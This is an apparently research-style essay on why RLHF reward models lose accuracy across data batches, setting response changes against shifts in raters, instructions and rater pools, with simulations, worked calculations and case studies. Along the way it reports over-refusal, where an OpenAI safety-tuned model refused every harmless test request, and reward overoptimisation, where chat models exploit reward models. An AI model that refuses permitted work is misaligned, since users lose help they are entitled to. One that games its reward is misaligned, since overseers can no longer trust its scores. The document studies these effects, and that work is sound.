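The calculation makes two large simplifications. It treats every pair in a set as having the same gap, when real gaps vary widely. If the score differences in each set follow a bell curve centered on zero, they would have to shrink by nearly 40% to lower accuracy from 74% to 67%. The calculation also assumes a reward model that always picks the response raters are more likely to prefer. Anthropic's reward model made mistakes, and if it made more of them on online pairs, the gaps would not need to shrink as much.

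Rejection sampling is a reason to expect gaps to narrow this much, since each response that workers saw was usually the highest-scoring of 16. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 varies only a little over half as much as a single response, so the gap between two such responses would be about 45% smaller than the gap between two ordinary ones. The fall from 74% to 70% requires a gap only 19% smaller. The actual narrowing was probably well short of 45%, because the reward model used for selection scored quality imperfectly and some comparisons were between different models. Even so, selection on this scale could plausibly have caused the entire drop between those two sets.

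### The same judges on easier and harder pairs

Both calculations assume that people find close pairs hard to judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports a measurement of this from an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The project's own researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from a single RL-tuned model. The researchers shared one idea of a good summary, so the difference of about 15 points came mainly from how hard the pairs were to judge.

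These figures also limit how accurate any reward model could be. Suppose a majority of judges, with share *p*, prefer one of two summaries. Two judges picked at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect reward model, which always picks the majority's choice, is right with probability *p*. If *p* is the same for every pair in a group, a perfect model would be 88.7% accurate where judges agree 80% of the time, and 77.4% accurate where they agree 65% of the time. Its accuracy would therefore fall by about 11 points from the easiest pairs to the hardest.

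OpenAI's training data shifted toward harder comparisons. Its first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons, all involving either a human-written summary or two samples from an early model trained on example summaries. The data for the fourth reward model also included about 8,700 comparisons between two summaries from the same RL-tuned model, the kind OpenAI's researchers found hardest. This order was partly accidental, since Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which models to sample. But any developer who keeps collecting pairs from the newest model will tend to see the same shift.

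### Why a sufficient cause may not be the real one

These calculations show that closer responses could have caused the declines, but other causes could produce the same figures.

The strength ratings in the Llama 2 calculation are also labels, and raters may have become stricter about them even though the responses got no closer in quality. The next table starts with the invented early batch and moves pairs down the scale until the ratings match the invented late mix. For simplicity, it treats the downgraded pairs as just as predictable as the rest.

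| Strength rating | Late mix | Accuracy if responses got closer | Accuracy if raters got stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 10% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Better | 25% | 67.5% | 78.1% |
| Slightly better | 35% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 30% | 54.7% | 58.8% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 68.5% |

A chart of ratings by batch, like Meta's, would look the same in both cases. But stricter raters only give the same pairs weaker ratings, so average accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy within the weaker ratings rises, because those ratings now include some easier pairs. Meta could have told the two cases apart by calculating accuracy for each strength rating in each batch.

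The Bradley-Terry calculation is similarly ambiguous, because its gap measures the difference between two responses relative to how consistently people judge them. Accuracy would fall from 74% to 67% if the real differences shrank by a third, or if they stayed the same but workers became about one and a half times as erratic. Bai and colleagues thought their workers had probably improved, which makes the second explanation unlikely at Anthropic, but the accuracy figures alone can't rule it out.

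### The comparison developers usually lack

To separate changed responses from changed judges, a developer can keep one reward model fixed and measure its accuracy three times:

- on old pairs, with the labels raters gave at the time;
- on the same old pairs, with labels raters give now;
- on new pairs, with labels raters give now.

Any difference between the old and new labels on old pairs is judgement change, because the pairs are identical. The difference between new labels on old pairs and new labels on new pairs is response shift. Developers usually have only the old labels on old pairs and the new labels on new pairs, so they can measure the total change but cannot separate it into these two parts.

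A small invented case shows why. A reward model has learned to favor longer answers. It agrees with raters on 70% of an old batch and 62% of a new one. Here are two opposite explanations:

- **The chat model changed.** Raters want informative answers, as they always did. Longer answers used to be more informative, but the new chat model has started to pad its answers. In a fifth of the new pairs the longer answer is now usually the worse one, and the reward model is right on only 30% of these.
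- **The raters changed.** The new chat model writes exactly like the old one, but raters have turned against long answers. In a fifth of the pairs they now usually choose the shorter answer where they would once have chosen the longer one, and the reward model is again right on only 30% of these.

Either way, the new batch gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. The next table adds a third possibility, in which 40% of the new pairs are too close to call and the reward model is right on half of those. The last column shows what would happen if the developer retrained the reward model on the new batch.

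| What happened | Old pairs, judged then | Old pairs, judged now | New pairs, judged now | New pairs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model began padding its answers | 70% | 70% | 62% | about 70% |
| Raters turned against long answers | 70% | 62% | 62% | about 70% |
| Many responses became too close to call | 70% | 70% | 62% | 62% |

As with the batches in *CharacterFlywheel*, a recovery after retraining means that close calls can't explain the whole decline, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from padding or a change in taste. Telling those two apart requires having today's raters label old pairs.

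Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, generalized this argument to any prediction model. They split a drop in performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to different outcomes for the same inputs. They can measure the second part only on inputs that are common in both periods, so they train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and give the most weight to the examples it can't reliably classify.

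This overlap may be very small for successive RLHF batches, because the prompts, the model and the typical response length all change. Asking raters to judge old pairs again creates overlap. An anchor comparison is a cheaper but less exact substitute.

Even the full three-way comparison can miss a preference change. If raters came to dislike something that old responses never contained, such as emoji, they would still judge the old pairs as before, and the developer would wrongly count the new dislike as response shift. Catching this would require the labels the raters would have given the new pairs before their preferences changed, which nobody can collect.

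### Choosing which old pairs to judge again

Educational testing has long used this kind of check, called trend scoring. When an exam question appears again in a later year, examiners often rescore a sample of the earlier answers. NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, expects agreement between the old and new scores to be about as high as agreement between two raters was in the earlier year, and within 8 percent of it for questions with two or three possible scores. RLHF needs the same baseline. If two raters in the first batch agreed on only 70% of pairs, 70% agreement between old and new labels is no sign of drift.

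The choice of old pairs to recheck can also make raters appear to have drifted when they haven't. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which scorers' behavior stays the same, but the usual analysis finds no drift, stricter scoring or more lenient scoring, depending only on which old answers were picked for rescoring. A developer who rechecked only pairs in which raters had called one response "significantly better" would have the same problem. Some of those ratings were too strong because of chance or haste, so many would be weaker the second time even if the raters' standards had not changed.

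Donoghue and Sgammato propose taking the old answers that received a given score and comparing their new scores with a second score from the original period. In simulations, this detected drift reliably where the usual analysis did not. To apply it to preference pairs, a developer must have some pairs judged twice in the first batch. Developers who collect one label per pair cannot add that baseline afterwards.

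### Dividing up judgement change

If a developer has old pairs judged again and the labels change, the reason may be a change in preferences, or it may be a change in the pool of raters, their instructions or their error rate.

When the pool of raters changes, the labels can change even if no rater's preferences do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, about four in ten involved different views on how long a response should be. If 14 of a project's 20 raters prefer longer answers, and 20 newcomers join of whom only 6 do, the share of labels favoring the longer answer falls from 70% to 50% on pairs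 that differ only in length.

A new pool of annotators may affect the strength ratings more than the choices. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house experts and annotators hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs and could answer "same quality". The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference and the other did not. Replacing one group with the other would therefore have changed whether a pair was called a tie much more often than it reversed the winner.

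New instructions can also change the labels, as Meta's revised safety guidelines may have done.

Errors include slips, misreadings and guesses. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined a sample of Anthropic's pairs and found some clear mistakes. In other pairs, both responses were harmful or wrong, and annotators had to pick one arbitrarily because they had no "both are bad" option. But where annotators disagreed most, the main causes were different thresholds for what matters (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%). Most of these are differences between people, so a new pool of annotators could change them.

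People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that, in two widely used datasets, the typical annotator gave inconsistent judgments on similar prompts. Discussion can remove some disagreement. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many of their first answers came more from overlooking something than from settled taste, although discussion also creates some pressure to agree.

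Random errors should roughly cancel out over many labels, but errors that many raters share would not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that sustained stress could push raters' judgments in a common direction, which would look like a change of preference, but they have not measured this effect. They also point out that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and usually don't record what raters had seen before. An outsider with such a dataset can tell when the labels changed but not whether the same people were giving them.

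A developer with better records could separate these causes by having old pairs judged again under different conditions. Returning to the invented case, suppose the reward model's accuracy on old pairs was 70% with the original labels and has the following values with new ones:

| Who judges the old pairs now | Instructions | Accuracy | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current raters | Current | 62% | |
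| Original raters | Current | 64% | 2 points, from the pool |
| Original raters | Original | 69% | 5 points, from the instructions |

That leaves only one point of the eight-point fall that could come from the original raters' own preferences and errors, and a change that small is hard to detect. If a fifth of the labels flip when people judge the same pairs again, the standard error on 1,000 pairs is about 1.4 points. The developer would need to have about 8,000 old pairs judged again for a one-point change to be two standard errors from zero.

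## Simulations in which the judge never changes

Few developers can bring back their original raters to judge old pairs again. Researchers can instead use a simulation to find out how much label drift can come from changes in the responses alone. They replace the raters with one large reward model, called the gold reward model, which labels every pair in every round. Its parameters stay fixed, so it would give a pair the same label in any round, and no preference can change.

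*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains the usual design. A gold model acts as the true judge, and reward models learn from its labels. The gold model is much larger than the reward models, to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Researchers use this design to study over-optimisation. As a chat model trains against a fixed reward model, its score from that reward model keeps rising, but its score from the gold model rises only for a while and then often falls.

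### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, applied this design to repeated rounds of data collection. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 short instructions for research on human feedback. The chat model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. All were versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. The judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

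1. The latest chat model wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labelled the better response in each pair.
3. A new small reward model trained on the labels.
4. PPO tuned the chat model against the small reward model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models.

They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds per method, and plotted the scores against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far tuning has moved the chat model from its starting point:

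KL = average of log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π_start is the same probability for the starting model, and the average runs over the tuned model's own responses. Identical models have a KL of zero. Responses in this simulation had at most 256 tokens, so a KL of 200 means that tuning, on average, more than doubled the probability of each token the model wrote.

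In the first round, the chat model's gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL passed about 200. The table compares that result with the results of three ways of training the fourth-round reward model. In all three, the chat model restarted from the same initial checkpoint.

| Reward model's training pairs | Number of pairs | Gold score of the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only (first-round result) | 1,000 | Negative beyond a KL of about 200 |
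| Newest round only | 1,000 | Stays positive |
| Equal samples from all four rounds | 1,000 | Stays positive, slightly higher than with the newest round only |
| Everything from all four rounds | 4,000 | Highest, especially at a KL of 50 to 200 |

The first two rows have the same number of pairs and the same judge, so the improvement between them comes from fresher responses. The last two rows have the same mixture of rounds, so the difference between them comes from the amount of data. The evidence on using only the newest round is a little weaker than the rest, because Wolf and colleagues completed only four seeds for that method.

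The improvement from the first row to the second parallels Anthropic's equal-size experiment, in which a chat model trained on comparisons from all three sets beat one trained on the base set alone. Anthropic's raters may have changed between those sets, but fresh data also helped in the simulation, where the judge stayed the same.

The gains shrank with each round and were small after the third, though some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the small and gold models' scores, which shows mismatches among the highest-scoring responses that an average would hide. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the chat model had moved far enough from its starting point.

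Reward models may always need fresh data, even if preferences stay constant. Wolf and colleagues explain this with the theory of performative prediction, which deals with models whose use changes the data they will face later. A reward model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the responses it led to produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge quickly to such a point only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different chat model.

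The starting model for each round also matters. When the researchers continued tuning the previous round's chat model instead of restarting, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, though fresh pairs kept arriving. Anthropic restarted from scratch each week, which is the more robust method in these simulations. If a developer kept tuning the same model, later batches could deteriorate because the model had collapsed, even though the raters judged exactly as before.

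Reward models go out of date even when preferences are constant by construction, so a project's need for fresh comparisons is not evidence that its raters' preferences changed.

### Why an unchanged judge is not enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that reward models fail in the same way as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The line is accurate on that stretch and wrong beyond it, and adding more points from the same stretch does not help. The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the judge exactly, so training finds the parameters that best match the judge on the responses in the training data.

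Let θ_old be the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from the starting chat model, and θ_new those with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current one. If L_new is the average loss on current pairs, then

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

The inequality holds by definition, since θ_new is the best possible choice for current pairs. The two sides are typically equal only before tuning begins. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting model would not close the gap, because they would only give a more precise estimate of θ_old.

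The proposed remedy needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old pairs but gives more weight to those that the current chat model would be likelier to produce. The weight for a pair with chosen response *y_c* and rejected response *y_r* is

w = [ π_now(y_c) · π_now(y_r) · P ] / [ π_start(y_c) · π_start(y_r) · P ],

where P is the probability that the judge prefers *y_c* to *y_r*. P cancels because the judge is the same at both times. If raters had changed their preferences in between, the two P terms would differ, and this weighting could not turn the old labels into the new ones.

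Ackermann and colleagues first demonstrated the mechanism on a toy problem, training a very small neural network to learn a bumpy reward function over a two-dimensional space. The network agreed with the true function on pairs near the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away. Reweighting the old data restored accuracy near the new position, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible, whereas ordinary training stalled early.

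They then trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The judge always chose the higher-scoring response, so its labels were not random. It scored summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO above the reference 62.9% of the time. With two rounds of reweighting, this rose to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, roughly three points.

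These results support the theory less than they seem to, because the method also loosens the penalty on how far the chat model moves. The penalty ordinarily keeps the model close to its starting point, but here it keeps the model close to its previous version. In a single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and reweighting twice brought it to 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the looser penalty.

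Ackermann and colleagues also reweighted the pairs very gently. To keep the estimates stable, they limited each weight and then raised it to the power 0.001. With their settings, no pair could gain more than about 0.2% in weight, and a pair that the current model was e²⁰⁰ times less likely to produce lost only about 18%. The inequality and the toy problem are better evidence for the mechanism than the language-model results.

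Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, also updated a reward model without collecting new human labels. They found that responses on AlpacaFarm more than doubled in length after PPO, so the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data. Their method samples ten responses per prompt, groups them by meaning, and creates new pairs in which a response from the largest group counts as the better one. On 805 test instructions, human evaluators preferred the resulting model to a fixed reference model 57.4% of the time, against 55.1% for ordinary PPO, a gap that could easily be chance. In Ackermann's tests, a reimplementation of the method did worse than ordinary PPO on summarisation.

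Evidence from real users is consistent with the simulations. Meta tuned two copies of one checkpoint for the social chat characters on its apps, using prompts from conversations with its latest model for one copy and prompts from conversations with earlier versions for the other. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the copy with recent prompts increased the depth of user engagement by 10.6% relative to the other. The two runs differed in their prompts, not in how raters judged responses.

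### Simulations that build the change in

To learn what a change of preference would look like, researchers have done the opposite and changed the judge on purpose. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, attached a time step to each training pair and let the judge's scores depend on it. They then modified DPO so that older pairs counted for less. A pair from step *t* in data ending just before step *T* gets the weight

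γ^(T − t − 1),

where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, the value in several of their experiments, a pair loses half its weight after about 14 steps.

In one experiment, 10,000 pairs covered 100 time steps. One reward model labeled the pairs until step 51, 66 or 81, when a second took over. The second also labeled all the test pairs. Ordinary DPO treated the outdated labels as noise, and when the two reward models disagreed on most pairs, it learned the first one's preferences. Discounting old pairs raised accuracy by up to 20 points in the worst cases, and it helped more when the switch came later, because fewer pairs then had labels from the second reward model.

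Gradual changes gave a similar result. When the judge moved from scoring helpfulness to scoring safety over the middle third of the data, discounting led by more than 10 points. In another dataset, the labels moved from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting kept accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues also report that discounting only matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, or when the two judges disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer. A real group of raters is unlikely to reverse its opinion on 70% of comparisons in a few months, so a realistic change might be too small for this method to reveal.

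*PEARL* (2026), a later simulation, tests a method for forgetting selectively when only some users change. In its gradual version, 75% of simulated users reverse their preferences over three training epochs and then stop changing. At any time, a changing user's reward for option *k* has moved a fraction α of the way from r(k) to its mirror image, r_max + r_min − r(k). All methods lost reward sharply in those three epochs, and the one that kept exploring during the change finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method. The paper excludes preferences that drift indefinitely as unrealistic, an assumption the simulation does not test.

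Under this formula, the difference between a user's rewards for two options shrinks to (1 − 2α) times its original size, reaches zero when the change is half complete, and then grows in the opposite direction. Someone who gradually reverses a preference is therefore nearly indifferent partway through. A slow reversal among Meta's raters would have raised the share of "unsure" strength ratings for a time, but so would an improvement in the responses.

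### Whether old batches help or hurt

The two kinds of simulation suggest a test that developers can run on existing data. They can train one reward model on the newest batch alone and another on all the batches, then compare the models' accuracy on held-out pairs from the newest batch. In the simulations, adding old pairs helped when the judge was fixed, but adding them at full weight did harm when the judge had changed enough. If old batches improve accuracy in the test, the judging rule has probably not changed much, and if they reduce it, the rule may have.

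A simple calculation shows how large a change the test could detect. Suppose that raters now judge a share *m* of the new pairs differently, and that old data raises accuracy by *g* points on the other pairs and lowers it by *h* points on these. Old data then hurts overall when

m > g / (g + h).

In Anthropic's fit, doubling the data added at most about one point, so *g* is about 1 if there are as many old pairs as new ones. On pairs where judgement has changed, the old and new labels would cancel out, and accuracy might fall from 70% to 50%, which makes *h* 20. The break-even share is then 1/21, or about 5%. If there are three times as many old pairs as new ones, the old labels outweigh the new ones on the changed pairs, accuracy there falls to perhaps 30%, and the extra data adds two points elsewhere, so the break-even share is again about 5%.

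That is far more sensitive than the 70% in Son's simulation, mainly because the calculation assumes plentiful data and a change confined to pairs that the reward model can recognise, such as those with one long and one short answer. Son's training set was small, and discounting with γ = 0.95 left the equivalent of only about 2,000 of its 10,000 pairs. With so little data, even badly outdated labels may help the reward model about as much as they mislead it.

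For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all rounds, which was the best policy in the fixed-judge simulation, but it has never published a comparison with a reward model trained on recent rounds alone. *CharacterFlywheel* comes closer to this comparison. The table shows the accuracy of four successive reward models on static chat data, where raters judged the last response in an existing conversation. Each model was trained on all batches up to the date in the first column.

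| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The last reward model is about equally accurate on all four batches. Training on the later batches did not lower its accuracy on the September pairs, and on interactive chats that accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.4%. Meta attributes this compatibility between batches to changing its annotation guidelines as little as possible. If raters had reversed their preferences on pairs of the same kind, no single reward model could have predicted both the old and the new labels well.

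This is moderate evidence against a large change in judgement. None of the four reward models was trained on the newest batch alone, so this is not the old-data test. The reward models also had 70 billion parameters, enough that they could learn to recognise which version of the chat model wrote a response and apply one rule to September's responses and another to December's.

### What else could tip the result

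Old batches can help even after raters have changed. The change may affect only a few pairs while the extra data improves predictions on all the others, or the newest batch may be so small that almost any additional labels are useful.

Older pairs can also do harm while the judge stays the same. Ackermann's inequality implies that, given enough new pairs, a misspecified reward model does best on the newest batch when it trains on that batch alone. Older pairs pull it towards a compromise between batches. Wolf and colleagues had only 1,000 pairs per round, so the benefit of more data outweighed this harm. Meta's last Llama 2 batch had nearly 250,000, and there the harm might outweigh the benefit. Careless labels from the first weeks of a project would also make old batches look harmful, even if the raters' preferences never changed.

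A result near zero is weak evidence either way. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained reward models on pairs of Reddit answers in one form, such as Korean translations, and then added pairs in another form, such as the English text. Both sets of preferences came from the same Reddit data. In twelve such comparisons, the added pairs changed accuracy by between −1 and +6 points and raised it by less than two points on average. Test sets of 1,000 pairs cannot reliably detect differences of that size.

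Noisy test labels can hide a benefit. In one experiment in *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged each pair. With one randomly chosen label per test pair, reward models trained on the new data scored 58.9% to 60.2%, about the same as an untrained baseline's 59.0%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the reward models scored 70.6% to 71.0% and the baseline scored 66.8%. A developer who runs the old-data test should therefore collect several labels for each held-out pair, even if the training pairs have only one.

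As a control, the developer could have one fixed model label every pair in every batch and repeat the test with those labels, which would make the result much easier to interpret. If old batches lower accuracy with the human labels but raise it with the fixed model's labels, the responses alone probably don't explain the drop, which leaves the raters, their instructions or their errors. If old batches lower accuracy with both sets of labels, the cause is more likely the limited reward model or the changed responses.

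### What a fixed judge leaves out

A gold reward model's scoring does not change through fatigue, practice, revised guidelines or exposure to many good responses. Wolf's simulation also drew its prompts from one pool throughout, whereas Meta made its prompts harder from round to round. The simulation shows that changes in the responses are enough to make a reward model go out of date, but it does not estimate how much of Meta's or Anthropic's drift came from such changes.

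The small scale could bias the result either way. Small reward models are more misspecified than large ones, which probably exaggerates how fast they go out of date, and Wolf's 160-million-parameter models held up better than the 70-million ones. But Wolf's best-performing chat models restarted from the same weak checkpoint every round and had limited room to improve, whereas a commercial chat model may change far more between batches. The choice of judge seems to matter less. Ackermann and colleagues' method still beat ordinary PPO, by 70.4% to 57.0%, when they replaced the gold reward model with labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial chat model.

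The simulations also vary only one cause at a time, while in a real project the responses and the judges' preferences may both change. Wolf used the same judge throughout while the responses changed. Son changed the judge in the language-model experiments but assigned the time steps to a fixed set of responses, so early and late pairs came from the same mix. A more informative simulation would run Wolf's four rounds with a judge that reverses a known share of its labels over the rounds, say 5% or 20%. That would show how large a preference change must be for the old-data test to distinguish it from the effect of a changing chat model.

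## Instructions and rater pools that changed during a project

In the simulations above, researchers chose when and how much the judge changed. In real projects, developers change the judge when they rewrite the instructions for raters, hire different raters or adopt new rules for discarding labels. Several developers have described such changes, though usually without counting the labels they affected.

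### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by tuning its GPT-3 language model with RLHF to follow written instructions. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, wrote example answers, ranked the models' responses and judged the finished models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors' instructions "evolved over the course of the project". OpenAI amended confusing passages, changed the list of questions about each response, and refined its idea of what it wanted to measure.

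The change most likely to reverse labels was in which criteria raters were told to put first. OpenAI had raters prioritize helpfulness to the user when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because this was "what we really care about". The evaluation instructions let a rater favor a less truthful or more harmful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse on the other two criteria, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice.

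Suppose a user asks for a cheerful leaflet persuading people with high blood pressure to replace their tablets with garlic. Response A is a lively, well-written leaflet that does this. Response B declines and instead offers a leaflet about garlic as part of a healthy diet. A rater thinks that A follows the request better and that B is safer and more accurate. Under the training instructions, the rater should choose A because helpfulness comes first. Under the evaluation instructions, the rater should choose B because A is far less truthful, could hurt someone and concerns medicine, so the exception does not apply. The rater's opinion of the two responses is the same in both cases.

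A little algebra shows how much such reversals could matter. If a reward model agrees with raters on a share *a* of pairs, new instructions reverse a share *s* of the labels, and the reward model was equally accurate on the affected pairs, its accuracy becomes

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s = a − s(2a − 1).

If a revision to the instructions reversed about one label in seven, accuracy would fall from 74% to 67%, which equals the whole decline that Anthropic reported between its base and online sets. This is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's decline, because it gave its workers few detailed rules, but it would be a serious candidate in any project with many. Outsiders can seldom check because, as Chalkidis found, developers rarely specify how they rank their objectives when these conflict.

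OpenAI trained InstructGPT on labels that put helpfulness first, then changed the order of priorities in its instructions for the final evaluations. Its account of the instructions does not mention relabeling any data. Raters in the final evaluations still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, probably because GPT-3 so often failed to do the task at all that the order of priorities seldom mattered. That order could determine which of two closely matched chat models raters prefer.

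OpenAI also changed the raters' form. Early in the project, raters marked whether each response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether a response denigrated a protected class or was unsuitable for a customer assistant. A plot of the share of "harmful" responses over the project would show a break caused by the new form.

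### A shortcut that nobody noticed

OpenAI had already learned in an earlier project that raters can follow a rule their employer never gave them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working for Scale AI saw four responses at a time and picked the best. In the "online" runs they labeled while the model was training, and the software retrained the reward model 19 times per run, always with at least 1,000 requests waiting for labels.

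After training on 60,000 labels, the summarization models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters had instructions to mark down inaccurate summaries but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. They preferred the copying models' summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues thought this showed a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality raters were judging. Checking for copying is quick, so a freelancer who mainly did that could work faster.

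The agreement figures in the paper's appendix fit this account. Two raters picked the same Reddit summary 46% of the time, two researchers 61% of the time, and a researcher and a rater 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Raters who agree with one another more than with the researchers may well share a habit that the researchers lack. But the main text gives 46% as the figure for researchers and raters, so one of the two passages is wrong.

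Collecting labels online made the shortcut harder to detect. Scale needed considerable effort to run its checks at that speed, and some of a poor rater's labels could already have gone into the reward model before Scale identified the rater. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

Scale's main check on freelancers also weakened as the model improved. Scale mixed in benchmark questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. All the benchmark responses came from the untuned model, so freelancers could tell them apart once tuning had changed the model's style. Anchor comparisons built from old responses have the same weakness. Raters who recognize them may take more care, which would make their labels look steadier than they usually are. Keeping some older models in the regular mix, as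 Meta did with its previous version, makes the anchors harder to spot.

Ziegler and colleagues reported that when an early version of their task asked raters to score each response from 1 to 10, the scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing model. Asking raters to choose the best of four responses, or the better of two, avoids this problem. Meta's strength ratings are open to the same kind of drift, though its chart of them is only weak evidence that it occurred.

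Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, as Meta later did, and keeping the reward model frozen while the language model trains. The developer then has more time to check each batch and can find careless raters before their labels harm training.

However, collecting labels in batches makes drift harder to explain. The gap between two batches is the natural time to introduce a new model, revise the instructions and hire raters. When all three happen together, the labels alone cannot show which one caused the drift. A developer could avoid this by having raters judge a few hundred pairs in each new batch under the previous instructions as well.

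### Safety labels that go out of date

By 2024 OpenAI was treating outdated safety labels as a normal part of RLHF. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a chatbot that its developer periodically retunes to match an updated policy on which requests to refuse and how. According to the paper, safety data can become outdated as guidelines change in response to more capable models or shifts in user behavior, and fixing it often requires relabeling or collecting new data.

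In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favored responses to people contemplating self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The raters had filled a gap in the instructions with what they knew. To fix such gaps, OpenAI audited a sample of labels every week and sent raters new instructions where necessary. For instance, it had first asked for "diverse" sets of responses and later had to explain with examples what it meant by diverse. Labels from before and after such a clarification come from different instructions, even though OpenAI wanted the same thing all along.

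OpenAI found that the first chat model it tuned on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test set. Raters had ranked four responses to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts included a needless refusal that they could rank low, so the reward model learned that refusing was nearly as good as helping. The safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data. Without discarding them or having raters judge them again, OpenAI replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained a second reward model on the modified data.

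The paper also includes a test with labels that were out of date. A chat model tuned against a reward model with outdated safety data refused too often, and adding the new method reduced its needless refusals by 10%. The age of the labels may not explain the excess refusals, because a model trained with the patched, up-to-date human labels also refused too often, and there the new method cut needless refusals by 16%. Both sets of labels may have made the models too cautious. OpenAI would have needed labels for the same pairs under both policies to isolate the effect of age.

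The new method is a set of explicit rules applied by a grader, which is itself a language model. The grader answers narrow yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or judges the user, and a simple formula turns the answers into a bonus or penalty added to the ordinary reward score. OpenAI needed 518 hand-labeled responses to tune the grader's prompts, and the largest grader answered about 94% of the questions correctly. When the policy changes, OpenAI edits the rules, and the new version applies to all the data at once. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used such rules since the launch of GPT-4.

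A grader of this kind would also be a cheap way to measure drift. A developer could run it twice on the same old pairs, first with last year's rules and then with this year's, and count how many rankings reverse. Because the responses and the grader stay the same, only the change in rules could cause the reversals, apart from the grader's mistakes. This works best for rules about refusals and tone, and less well for judgments such as which of two essays is better.

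### The Model Spec as a rulebook for raters

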